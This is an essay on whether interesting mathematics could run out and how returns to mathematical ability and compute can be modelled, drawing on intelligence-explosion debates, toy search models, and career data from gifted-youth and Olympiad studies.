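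In the other case, order matters, so three symbols give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ strings of length 100 and 3 × 10⁹⁵ of length 200. Definitions hardly shorten most of these strings, because most have no pattern to exploit. Even with only two basic symbols, it would take about a thousand defined names to make every long string ten times shorter, and about 10³⁰ to make every one a hundred times shorter.

In this model, human mathematics resembles the tallies. It is the small part of all possible mathematics that a modest number of definitions can shorten enormously. It grows polynomially while the whole grows exponentially, so its share of the whole shrinks towards zero. This helps to explain why a program that makes deductions at random finds almost nothing that anyone wants.

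But the polynomial growth in the number of tallies continues without limit as they get longer, so the model gives no reason to expect an end. It also gives little reason to expect interest to last. Inventing decimal notation was clever, but we aren't interested in each of the endlessly many large numbers we can write with it. On Schmidhuber's account of interest, in which a learner values getting better at compression, an endless supply requires infinitely many new ways to compress. The model shows only that one good way can cover infinitely many cases.

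### Whether the best comes first

Even if mathematics never ends, we might already have found the best of it. Bostrom takes this worry seriously in *Deep Utopia*, though he writes about interesting lives and discoveries in general. He separates the feeling of boredom, which an advanced civilization could presumably remove by altering brains, from the question of whether there would still be anything interesting to do. People can discover evolution or relativity only once. If a field has a limited number of truths this fundamental, later researchers will have only less fundamental ones to find. Individual lives seem to follow the same pattern. When a baby learns that things continue to exist when they are out of sight, that is more important than anything a professor learns in a typical year.

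The mathematician John Allen Paulos has made a point about records that supports this worry. Suppose we draw numbers at random and call each number that beats all the earlier ones a record. The first draw is always a record. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and so on. The expected number of records in n draws is therefore

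1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

In a series of independent random draws, the expected number of records, meaning draws higher than all earlier ones, is 5.2 after a hundred draws and only 14.4 after a million. After a million draws, there is an even chance that the next million will contain no record. If discoveries were like this, the record-setting ones would come mostly at the start, and later mathematicians would wait longer and longer for another, though the number of records would keep growing without limit.

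The formula gives the number of records but not their size. If the numbers can't exceed 10, new records must eventually beat the old ones by tiny amounts. But if the numbers come from a distribution in which half of the draws above any level are also above twice that level, then half of new records are at least double the previous record, however late they come. To know whether the greatest discoveries are behind us, we would need to know which kind of distribution discoveries come from, and the list of records so far is usually too short to determine that.

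The number of draws also changes over time. Each doubling of the total adds about 0.7 records on average. If the total number of results doubled every twenty years, records would arrive at a steady rate of about one every 29 years. The model is therefore compatible with a steady stream of great discoveries, but this doesn't refute the pessimist, because keeping the rate steady takes exponentially growing effort.

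Discoveries differ from random draws in several ways, some of which make the outlook worse and others better. Mathematicians choose their problems, and if they can recognise the most valuable ones and solve them first, there could be even fewer late records than the formula predicts. But mathematicians also improve their methods, and if the numbers in a series of draws drift steadily upwards, records keep coming at a steady rate without any growth in effort.

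The biggest difference is that one discovery can make others possible. Hadari and Koberda give the example of Robert Langlands's seventeen-page letter to André Weil, which proposed links between distant parts of mathematics and has led to thousands of pages of research and several Fields Medals. Nobody could have found those later results before the letter, because nobody had the concepts to state them. Similarly, David Kazhdan's Property (T) looked like an obscure condition when he introduced it, but turned out to have consequences in many areas.

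Old results also have an unfair advantage when people judge greatness by what later mathematicians built on them. Mathematicians have had more than two thousand years to build on Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, but only a year to build on a theorem proved last year. This partly explains why the greatest discoveries seem to have come early. The impression may also be partly true, since nobody can introduce the idea of proof again, and it's hard to think of a future discovery that would matter as much to mathematics.

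### The case that novelty never ends

By contrast, Kaarel Hänni argues in *An Advent of Thought* (2025) that mathematics and thinking are both infinite, in the sense that after any finite time people have completed only an infinitesimal part of them. On this view, someone who has proved a million theorems is no closer to finishing than someone who has proved ten. Hänni considers technology equally endless, because there is always more to invent.

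This seems right about the amount of mathematics, but it doesn't settle how much of the value is left. If each discovery were worth half as much as the one before, the first ten would contain 99.9% of all the value. The claim that we are always just getting started assumes that the value of later discoveries doesn't fall off like this. The endlessness of mathematics doesn't imply that assumption, but Hänni's picture of thinking makes it plausible, since new concepts change what people can think about.

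Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, addressed the value of later discoveries in a series of posts on "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009. He acknowledged that learning uses up novelty, and that a cleverer learner uses it up faster because it sees more problems as instances of one it has already solved. A child can enjoy many games of noughts and crosses, but once the child knows how to force a draw, every game is much the same.

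On the other hand, a smarter mind can understand insights that a duller one can't. Yudkowsky argues that humans have access to a wider range of novelty than chimpanzees do, by much more than the difference in brain size. If that pattern continues, a mind that keeps growing will find new things to learn faster than it exhausts the old ones. This is close to Leibniz's reply, but it adds a claim about rates. The evidence for that claim is thin, because it comes from a single comparison between species. Human language and writing could also have been one large jump rather than a step in a continuing trend.

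Yudkowsky's best example is the Busy Beaver numbers, which he suggests require an infinite series of insights that no single more general insight can replace. The first half of this claim is well supported. Any fixed set of sound axioms that a program can list determines only finitely many of the values, so finding more of them forever would require new principles infinitely many times. No reasoner, however clever, could therefore reduce all of mathematics to a routine.

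It's less clear that the new principles would be insights, since they might be brute facts like the bits of Chaitin's Omega. The known cases are more encouraging. Proving Goodstein's theorem, for example, needs an idea about ordinals that is beautiful and useful elsewhere. But mathematicians found that example because it is interesting, so it isn't a fair sample of future cases. The Busy Beaver numbers guarantee endless novelty in a strict sense, but we don't know how much of it anyone would enjoy.

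### Whose interest counts

The supply could also end for people but continue for machines. Ruelle describes two ways this might happen. A computer might prove a theorem that interests us with a proof we can't follow, or it might find a theorem whose statement has no reasonably short translation into human language. We might know that the second kind of theorem was important, because it implied conjectures we understand, and still be unable to make sense of it. Ruelle compares our position to that of a chimpanzee watching a scientist read a book on Galois theory.

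The second case challenges the premise that an interesting theorem must be short enough to grasp. If only human grasp counts, such a theorem isn't interesting, although it may explain much that is interesting. It seems more natural to say that the theorem is interesting and we are missing out. But then the limit on length depends on the reader, and a machine can easily grasp some theorems that are too long for us.

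Ruelle also asks how much of the structure of mathematics comes from logic and how much from humans. Any reasoner has a logical reason to reuse results, because proving similar things repeatedly is wasteful. That should lead a machine to develop lemmas and theories of some sort. But people also prefer short formulations and understandable arguments, and a machine with a huge memory might not. Ruelle fears that its mathematics could have no structure that humans would recognise.

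According to Chaitin, Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) gives examples which suggest that creatures on another planet might develop a workable mathematics that we would struggle to recognise as mathematics. Wolfram also believes that nearly all mathematical questions are either trivial or impossible to answer. If so, the mathematics that people enjoy comes from the very small share of questions in between, which they find by choosing carefully. That share can still contain infinitely many questions, just as the primes never run out even though they become rarer among larger whole numbers. But a machine that chose questions at random would almost never pick one of them.

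Choosing questions may already be harder to automate than proving results. Hadari and Koberda cite a complaint that a large collection of AI results OpenAI released in October 2026 contained few conjectures. They think most of the visible output has added accepted statements without changing the concepts or the questions as much. If machines only answered questions that people had thought of, the supply of interesting mathematics might run down even though each answer was new. But Hadari and Koberda see no reason why AI should stop there, and expect that it may eventually develop its own ways of organizing mathematics.

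Their proposed experiments could help show how much interest depends on the community. They imagine a thousand artificial communities, isolated from one another, each with far more computing capacity than all human mathematicians together. One community might rely only on experiments with examples, and another might use a logic that tolerates contradictions. All of them could share a goal, such as explaining why some phenomenon occurs and developing whatever concepts they need. A separate system would then compare the results.

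If communities with very different standards kept arriving at groups, primes and continuity, we would have good evidence that what makes these ideas interesting doesn't depend only on human taste. If each community instead developed concepts that the others found pointless, each would have its own supply of interesting mathematics, and some of these supplies might end while others didn't.

Barkeshli and colleagues ask whether it is possible to define an "ideal" human mathematics that includes what people could discover as well as what they already have. They would like to define it by the structure of proofs, without referring to what the statements mean to us. But they don't assume that such a definition exists, or that human mathematics had to develop as it did. They compare its development to the history of life, in which natural selection strongly constrains what can happen but chance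 events still decide a great deal.

One natural definition of interesting mathematics is all the mathematics that people would find interesting if they had as much time as they wanted. If people keep their present brains, Leibniz's count makes this collection finite, though enormous. If they can improve their brains, it may be infinite, but there is no longer one obvious collection. People who enlarged their memories might lose interest in short, elegant statements, which we may admire partly because we can't hold long ones in our heads. Others might keep that taste and develop it further. We can't use logic to decide which of their interests should count as ours.

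## How returns to intelligence in mathematics can be modelled

The same progress can look like diminishing returns on one scale and growing returns on another. Suppose a reasoner works through a long list of problems, and each step in ability halves its error rate:

| Step | Error rate | Success rate | Average number of problems per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 80% | 5 |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
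| 2 | 5% | 95% | 20 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 40 |

The three steps add 10, 5 and 2.5 points to the success rate, so returns diminish by that measure, but they grow when measured by the number of problems per error, which rises by 5, 10 and 20. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an extreme version, in which the average time between failures goes to infinity while the success rate only reaches 100%.

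Chess has the same difficulty. A player whose Elo rating is 100 points above an opponent's should score about 64% of the available points in their games. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where a player three times as strong as another has 3 to 1 odds of winning. Every 400 Elo points multiply strength by ten. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year therefore improves at a constant rate in Elo, while its strength grows by a third every year.

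The computer scientist Ed Felten considers Elo the more natural scale. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he notes that the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes that are each 200 Elo points wide. But this only shows how chess officials prefer to sort players, so it is weak evidence that 200 points represent the same amount of skill among beginners as among grandmasters.

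Some facts stay true when the scale changes. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, however slowly. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Switching between similar measures therefore can't change whether discovery has a ceiling, but it can change whether returns diminish, as taking a logarithm can. The success rate isn't similar to the other measures because it can't exceed 100%.

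### Scales for mathematical ability

Success rates are easy to measure. Felten's *Singularity Skepticism 4* (Freedom to Tinker, 2018) turns to error rates after finding numerical measures of intelligence full of complications. But a success rate depends on which problems are on the list. Once a reasoner solves them all, its score stops rising, even if it goes on to solve problems a hundred times as hard.

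Another option is to measure how much time a reasoner saves. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares how long people and AI models take on a public collection of problems that combine mathematics with programming. In one example, a person spends 30 minutes on the mathematics and two hours writing the program, while a model spends 45 minutes on the mathematics and 15 writing the program. The model finishes in less than half the time but takes 50% longer on the mathematics, so the total time saved doesn't show which is faster at mathematics. Time saved also can't compare two reasoners on a problem that only one of them would ever solve.

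Ability could instead be measured by the hardest problem a reasoner can solve, which requires a measure of difficulty. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* treats the difficulty of a proof as the length of the sequence of hints that a searcher would have to find. This seems close to what mathematicians mean when they call a proof hard, but it depends on what the searcher already knows, since a step that one person would need as a hint may be routine for another.

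A fourth scale measures ability by the compute that a weaker reasoner would need to match it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, so two years of better methods have about the same effect as nine times the hardware. Ratios are meaningful on this scale, which is an advantage over Elo.

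How much compute it takes to make up for less ability depends on the problem. If each step of a proof has ten options, searching blindly takes about 50,000 times as much compute as searching from both ends for a 10-step proof, and five billion times as much for a 20-step one. Sometimes extra compute can't make up for less ability at all. For example, no amount of compute can prove Goodstein's theorem from Peano arithmetic alone.

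### A model that joins supply and reach

A simple model can connect the supply of interesting mathematics with the returns to finding it. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the number it depends on most.

Suppose a problem of difficulty d costs 2^d operations, as it would if the searcher had to find d hints and each was a choice between two options. Suppose there are b^d interesting problems at difficulty d, counted in units of however many there are at difficulty 0. A reasoner that can spend B operations on any one problem can then solve everything up to difficulty D = log₂ B. The number of problems in reach is

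1 + b + b² + … + b^D

If b is below 1, interesting problems become rarer as they get harder, and this sum never exceeds 1/(1 − b). If b is 1, the sum is D + 1, so it grows like the logarithm of B. If b is above 1, the last few terms dominate, and the sum grows like b^D, which equals B^(log₂ b). For example, it grows like B^0.58 when b is 1.5 and like B when b is 2.

| b | B = 2²⁰ (about a million) | B = 2³⁰ (about a billion) | B = 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) |
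|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 21 | 31 | 41 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 575,000 | 33 million |
| 2 | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion | 2.2 trillion |

In every row, a thousand times the compute raises the hardest solvable difficulty by ten levels. When b is 0.5, those levels contain almost no problems. They multiply the number of problems in reach by about 58 when b is 1.5, and by about a thousand when b is 2. Someone tracking only the difficulty of the hardest solved problem could not tell these cases apart.

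The budget B applies to each problem separately, so the total compute used is larger than B. If the reasoner has a fixed total T and starts with the easiest problems, solving everything up to difficulty D takes about (2b)^D. The number solved then grows like T^0.37 when b is 1.5, and like the square root of T when b is 2. Returns to total compute always diminish in this model because the easiest problems are solved first, but the number solved still grows without limit for any b of at least 1.

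*NOVA* (2026) contains a related model in which the resources needed for N discoveries grow as a power of N. Its illustrative powers are 2 for elementary mathematics, 1.5 for competition problems and 1.2 for research. In the model above, the power is 1 + 1/log₂ b, so these correspond to b = 2, 4 and 32. Using 1.2 for research therefore amounts to assuming that whenever problems take twice the resources to solve, there are 32 times as many of them. *NOVA* presents all three powers as heuristic, and the one for research looks very optimistic.

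Problems also differ in value. If the value of a typical problem changes by a factor v with each level of difficulty, the total value in reach follows the same formula with b × v in place of b. Suppose b is 1.5, so that problems never run out, but a typical problem is worth only 60% as much as one on the level below. Then b × v is 0.9, and the total value can never exceed ten units. Conversely, if b is 0.8 but the value of a typical problem doubles with each level, b × v is 1.6 and the total value grows without limit, even though each level has fewer problems than the one below.

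### Adding ability to the model

So far only compute has varied. One way to add ability is to assume that a problem of difficulty d takes c^d operations, where c falls from 2 towards 1 as the reasoner gets better at ignoring bad options.

With a budget of 2⁴⁰ operations, the reasoner reaches difficulty 40 when c is 2 and difficulty 80 when c falls to about 1.41, the square root of 2. Reaching difficulty 80 through compute alone would take about a trillion times the budget. The value of the improvement depends on the supply of interesting problems. When b is 1, the number in reach only grows from 41 to 81. When b is 1.5, it grows from 33 million to about 370 trillion. When b is 0.5, it stays at about 2, because almost no interesting problems exist at the higher difficulties.

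Whether returns to ability diminish here depends on what counts as an equal step. Cutting c from 2 to 1.9 raises the reachable difficulty by about 3 levels, and cutting it from 1.2 to 1.1 raises it by about 139. If equal cuts in c are equal steps in ability, returns grow even when b is 1. But the later cuts may be much harder to achieve. If each took a hundred times as much research as the one before, returns to that research could still be falling.

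The model is too simple in at least two ways. It assumes that c is the same at every difficulty, but real methods often work well on small cases and fail on large ones. It also treats the difficulty of a problem as fixed.

### Arguments that returns diminish

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI's capabilities, argued in March 2026 that intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. In posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on the blog Noahpinion, Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters. Chollet thinks that smart people are close to the bound but not at it, and that people can get most of machines' other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, from tools.

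Mathematics certainly has a bound of this kind, since even a perfect reasoner has to write its proofs down. But a reasoner close to the bound at each step can still be far from it overall, because small imperfections multiply along a proof. A good prover with 1.1 effective options per step and 10²⁰ attempts can reach proofs of about 480 steps. Reducing the options to 1.01 is a slight improvement at each step, but it extends the reach to about 4,600 steps.

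A 1973 result by Leonid Levin gives a more formal version of the bound. Levin described a method that runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs larger shares of the time, and checks every answer. If a program of L bits can find a proof in t steps, Levin's method finds one in about 2^L × t steps, plus some time for checking. So as problems get harder, no program can be faster than Levin's method by more than a fixed factor. The method is optimal in that sense but useless in practice, because the factor is about 10³⁰¹ even when the better program is only a thousand bits long, which is very short. So even if ability has a bound, there can be an enormous range of ability below it.

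If AI systems stopped improving, that wouldn't show they had reached Chollet's bound either. Ord lists several lower ceilings at which progress could stall. For example, even the best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible method.

In an earlier post for CITP, from January 2018, Felten showed that the Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had both grown exponentially at similar rates. If designing smarter machines is like chess, then making machines exponentially more intelligent produces only linear improvements in their designs. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then over time T it grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten, who has studied complexity theory, finds such diminishing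 returns very plausible.

The argument depends only partly on the choice of Elo, because chess programs had diminishing returns even when their strength is measured by the odds of winning. Felten gives a historical growth rate of about 50 Elo points a year for chess programs and 60% a year for computing power. In terms of odds, the programs improved by about a third a year, which is exponential but slower than the hardware. On these figures, strength grew like compute to the power 0.6, and ten times the compute multiplied the odds of winning by about four. Counting better algorithms as well would roughly halve that exponent.

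Chess also has a ceiling that mathematics as a whole lacks. Every position has a best move, and a player who always finds it can't improve. Felten cites an estimate that perfect play corresponds to an Elo rating of about 3600, and in early 2018 the best programs were already within about 100 to 200 points of it. A single conjecture has a ceiling too, since once somebody has proved it, all that remains is to find a nicer proof. But mathematicians can then move on to a harder problem, which players who have nearly perfected chess can't do within the game.

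The most general argument is that capability rises only with the logarithm of compute. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents this as one of several positions in the debate. On this view, most search spaces grow exponentially and the easiest discoveries come first, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself gains only about log(w). Reinvesting that gain makes almost no difference. If w is a million, log₂(w) is about 19.93, and adding those 20 or so units to w still leaves the logarithm at about 19.93.

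Some measurements look even worse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord describes a scaling trend in which halving an AI system's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error. The trend has held over many orders of magnitude, but Ord calls it pretty bad.

In the model with b^d problems at difficulty d, the hardest difficulty in reach is exactly the logarithm of the budget, yet when b is 2 the number of problems in reach doubles whenever the budget does. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. If the budget for a single problem grew at that rate, the hardest difficulty in reach would rise by a steady 3.3 levels a year. The number of problems in reach would also rise steadily if b were 1, but would nearly quadruple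 every year if b were 1.5. An argument that returns are logarithmic therefore needs a further premise about how many interesting problems there are at each level, and complexity theory doesn't supply one.

### Reinvesting gains in ability

The philosopher David Chalmers put the case for sustained returns in what he called the proportionality thesis. In the version Yudkowsky quotes, when systems of a certain class become more intelligent, the systems they can design become more intelligent by the same amount.

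For example, if a system is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the system it designs will be 10% more intelligent than it is. After ten generations, intelligence is about 2.6 times its original level. If each gain is instead half as large as the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The thesis is hard to test because it requires a scale of intelligence on which two increases can be equal.

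Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. Suppose each neutron leads to k new ones on average. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one initial neutron leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k), including itself. That total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing. The first artificial pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006. For intelligence, k would measure how much further improvement an AI can get by reinvesting an improvement in itself. If k is near 1, a small difference in returns could therefore change the outcome enormously.

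Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue against the logarithmic view. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence required exponentially more work. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that this argument is incredibly oversimplified. The comparison does count against the idea that returns had already collapsed by the time our ancestors appeared. But evolution made brains larger as well as better organised, and it did not select for the ability to prove theorems, so we can learn little from it about mathematics at a much higher level.

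Yudkowsky's stronger point is that people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Calculus gave later mathematicians a better tool, but not a larger memory or faster neurons. An AI could improve both its tools and itself. This would change how fast its ability rises, but not necessarily how much each increase is worth. If few interesting problems remain at higher difficulties, an AI that improves itself explosively will run out of them sooner.

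### Why complexity leaves room for large advantages

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen rejects nearly every step of the argument from computational complexity. The argument is that hard problems can be solved only when they are small, so the best reasoner can solve problems only slightly larger than its rivals can. Those problems would then bring only slightly larger rewards, which would have only small consequences in the long run.

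One objection is that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two programs can belong to the same complexity class while one runs a million times as fast as the other. In the model with 2^d operations, a program that is a million times as fast can solve problems about 20 levels harder in the same time. When b is 1.5, this multiplies the number of problems in reach by more than 3,000.

Small advantages can also accumulate. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, with the program Komodo, rated 3358. The Elo formula predicts that Komodo would score about 94% of the points. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This example applies better to contests than to discovery. A reasoner that proves a theorem a day before another wins the race, but mathematics gets the theorem only a day sooner. In mathematics,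 small advantages matter most when they accumulate within a long proof, or when one result helps to prove the next.

Gwern also notes that people can describe the same curve relating intelligence to computation in two ways. The writer Ramez Naam argued that if each fixed amount of computation adds less intelligence than the last, growth must fade. It is equally correct to say that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the one before, which doesn't imply that growth has to stop. Growth continues as long as the reasoner can get more computation, and that depends on energy and hardware, which Naam's argument doesn't address.

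### When a new idea makes problems cheaper

The best reply to the argument from hard search is that new concepts can reduce the work needed to solve a whole class of problems. For example, removing two opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 squares, and we can ask whether 31 dominoes can cover them if each covers two adjacent squares. If a program tries arrangements one by one, the search grows exponentially with the size of the board. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. The same argument works for every board with an even number of squares along each side.

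In the model, colouring the squares made the number of hints, d, small for infinitely many problems at once, without making the search for hints any faster. Suppose a new concept lowered the difficulty of every problem by 20 levels. A reasoner that could previously solve problems up to difficulty 40 could then solve those up to the old difficulty 60 with the same compute. When b is 1.5, it could solve more than 3,000 times as many problems as before.

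A reasoner that often finds such concepts could see growing returns, because each one makes it easier to explore the area where the next might be found. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* notes that research problems often need new definitions or partial theories before anyone can make progress on them. This distinguishes them from problems already selected as solvable with known tools.

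But new concepts may get harder to find too, and the same model could apply to finding them, with its own value of b. There may also be limits to what any one concept can do. The colouring argument proves that dominoes can't cover a board with two opposite corners missing, but if someone removes one square of each colour, the colours balance and the argument doesn't settle whether dominoes can cover the rest. They always can, but proving this takes another idea. Nobody knows whether the supply of ideas that make whole classes of problems easier is more like the case where b is below 1 or the case where it is above 1.

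### Where mathematics has an advantage over other fields

Mathematics satisfies some of the assumptions behind high returns better than most subjects do. The clearest example is that proofs are easy to check. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. After 460 attempts, it has a 99% chance of having found at least one, and a proof checker can identify it. In a subject without a reliable check, the same system would produce 460 answers, most of them wrong, with no easy way to tell which are right. The extra compute would therefore be worth much less.

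Checking also helps train models. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has come from rewarding models for answers that a program can verify, and that performance may level off where no such reward exists.

Mathematicians also rarely have to wait for experiments. A biologist may need years of experiments to test a hypothesis, so a tenfold gain in ability might save only a small part of the total time. If thinking and experiments each take half of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the total. In pure mathematics, nearly all of the work is thinking, calculating and checking, so much less holds back a more able reasoner.

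Mathematics also lacks the randomness that limits prediction elsewhere, since chance plays no part in whether a statement follows from given axioms. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people are already close to the best possible performance at tasks such as forecasting elections, because chance decides much of the outcome. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that extra reasoning has diminishing returns in open-ended, real-world domains, where reliable information is limited, while more compute greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as theorem proving.

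These advantages apply more to proving theorems than to choosing what to prove. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a new definition, but not that the definition was worth making. The best single guide Gangloff found to a definition's worth is its later use, which takes time to appear. A reasoner can shorten the wait by developing the consequences of many definitions itself, but it still has to decide which consequences count in a definition's favour. Feedback on these choices is slower and less certain, and more ability could yield less here than in the search for proofs.

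## What human careers show about returns to mathematical ability

The models above depend on numbers that nobody has measured, such as how many more discoveries greater ability produces. Human careers are the closest thing to a measurement, because psychologists can test young people's mathematical ability and find out decades later what they achieved.

### A college test at age twelve

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test meant for American college applicants four or five years older. Very able children get nearly everything right on ordinary school tests, but their SAT scores differ by hundreds of points. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes the careers of three groups that qualified at different levels.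 The table covers only the men, because the most selective group included just 24 women.

| | Top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 200 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average SAT mathematics score as children | 537 | 567 | 729 |
| Bachelor's degree in mathematics | 7.5% | 10.3% | 30.6% |
| Doctorate in mathematics by 33 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Any doctorate by 33, including law and medicine | 26% | 31% | 50% |

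About 1% of Americans have a doctorate, so all three groups did very well, and the ablest did best. It is harder to tell whether returns diminish. The share with any doctorate rises by about 16 percentage points per 100 SAT points between the first two groups, and by about 12 between the second and third. But the first group came mainly from around Baltimore in the early 1970s and the third from across the whole country a decade later, so ability isn't the only difference between them.

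*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) avoided this problem by comparing people within the same group. The top quarter had averaged 620 on the mathematics test and the bottom quarter 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter had more doctorates, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports a similar pattern for scientific publications among more than 2,300 people, ranked by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. In the top quarter 13.2% held a patent, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter, even though everyone in both quarters was in the top 1% for their age.

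These results contradict a popular belief that ability stops mattering above some threshold. In 2005, 79 scientists and academic administrators wrote in the journal *Science* that there was little evidence that the very highest scorers had more successful scientific careers. They may have been misled by what statisticians call range restriction. Suppose test scores and later success have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Now consider only a group whose scores vary a quarter as much. If each point is worth as much as before, and luck and other factors vary as much as before, the correlation in this group is

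(0.5 × 0.25) / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.25²) ≈ 0.14

A professor who meets only students with high scores would therefore see almost no connection between scores and success, even though ability matters as much as ever. Tests with low ceilings make this worse. In the early 2000s, 30% of people who took the quantitative part of the main American graduate admissions test scored at least 700 out of 800 (Benbow and Lubinski, 2009, *Extending Sandra Scarr's Ideas About Development to the Longitudinal Study of Intellectually Precocious Youth*).

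Another possible explanation is that high scorers get into better programmes, and their degrees then help their careers. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, compared 1,586 people with others who had the same level of degree. Among people with doctorates, for example, those with higher childhood scores were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

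The effect of help the children received after the test is harder to rule out. The study also provided educational services, including summer programmes in which able children covered a full high school course in three weeks. A reader comment beneath Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* quotes the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of one high-scoring sample had some form of academic acceleration. If the highest scorers got the most help, part of their later advantage came from it. The review article *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports the same pattern within the top 1% in random samples. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to families who sign up for talent searches, but the random samples don't separate the effect of ability from the effect of the opportunities it attracts.

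### What an Olympiad point is worth

Few people in Stanley's study became mathematicians. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) gives much better evidence about mathematics. It follows all 4,710 people whose last appearance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students, was between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, so the maximum score is 42. The average was 16.

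Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations. At those rates, someone with a perfect score would have about twice as many publications and three times as many citations as an average contestant. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones. The table shows how an extra point was related to three other achievements, including winning the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and being invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

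| Achievement | Share of all contestants | Increase per extra point, in percentage points | Increase relative to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1 | about 5% |
| Congress speaker | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 | 15% |

An extra point raised the average contestant's chances of rarer achievements by a larger percentage. The last row is based on only about ten medallists, so its exact figure is unreliable, but other comparisons show the same pattern. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading departments.

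Most contestants never became mathematicians, so high scorers published more partly because they were more likely to enter the field. But *Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), an earlier draft, found that high scorers also produced more among contestants who did become mathematicians.

In the draft, Agarwal and Gaulé also tested whether early success leads to later success. A medal might impress universities, and mathematicians might pay more attention to work by someone they have already heard of. They compared contestants who barely won a medal with those who barely missed one, since the two groups have almost the same ability. The medal made no detectable difference to their later careers. This is good evidence against an effect of medals, but fame could still matter later, since people may read and cite everything else by a mathematician who has proved a famous theorem.

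Agarwal and Gaulé found that Olympiad contestants from low-income countries later produced roughly 29% fewer publications and received roughly 43% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They report the gaps as 34% and 56%, but those are differences in logarithms, which overstate large drops. On the logarithmic scale, coming from a low-income country cancelled out the advantage of about twelve Olympiad points, slightly more than the standard deviation of the scores. Circumstances can therefore matter as much as a large difference in ability.

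Agarwal and Gaulé can't say exactly why. Universities may be worse in poorer countries, contestants there may need better-paid work, or they may have trained harder for the competition, in which case the same score would indicate less underlying ability. They use "talent" to mean problem-solving capacity as a teenager, whether innate or gained through practice. Their *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (2026) studies training through a randomised trial of an 18-week advanced programme, involving 620 gifted students from 44 countries. However, the trial is about learning, and gains in learning may or may not lead to more research twenty years later.

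### The burden of knowledge

Even if greater ability keeps helping, discoveries may come to take more work. The economist Benjamin Jones proposed one reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005). Before people can add to a field, they have to learn what others have found, and that takes longer as the field grows. Jones predicted that innovators would respond by studying longer, specialising more narrowly and working in bigger teams. He found all three trends in patent records and the ages of about 55,000 inventors.

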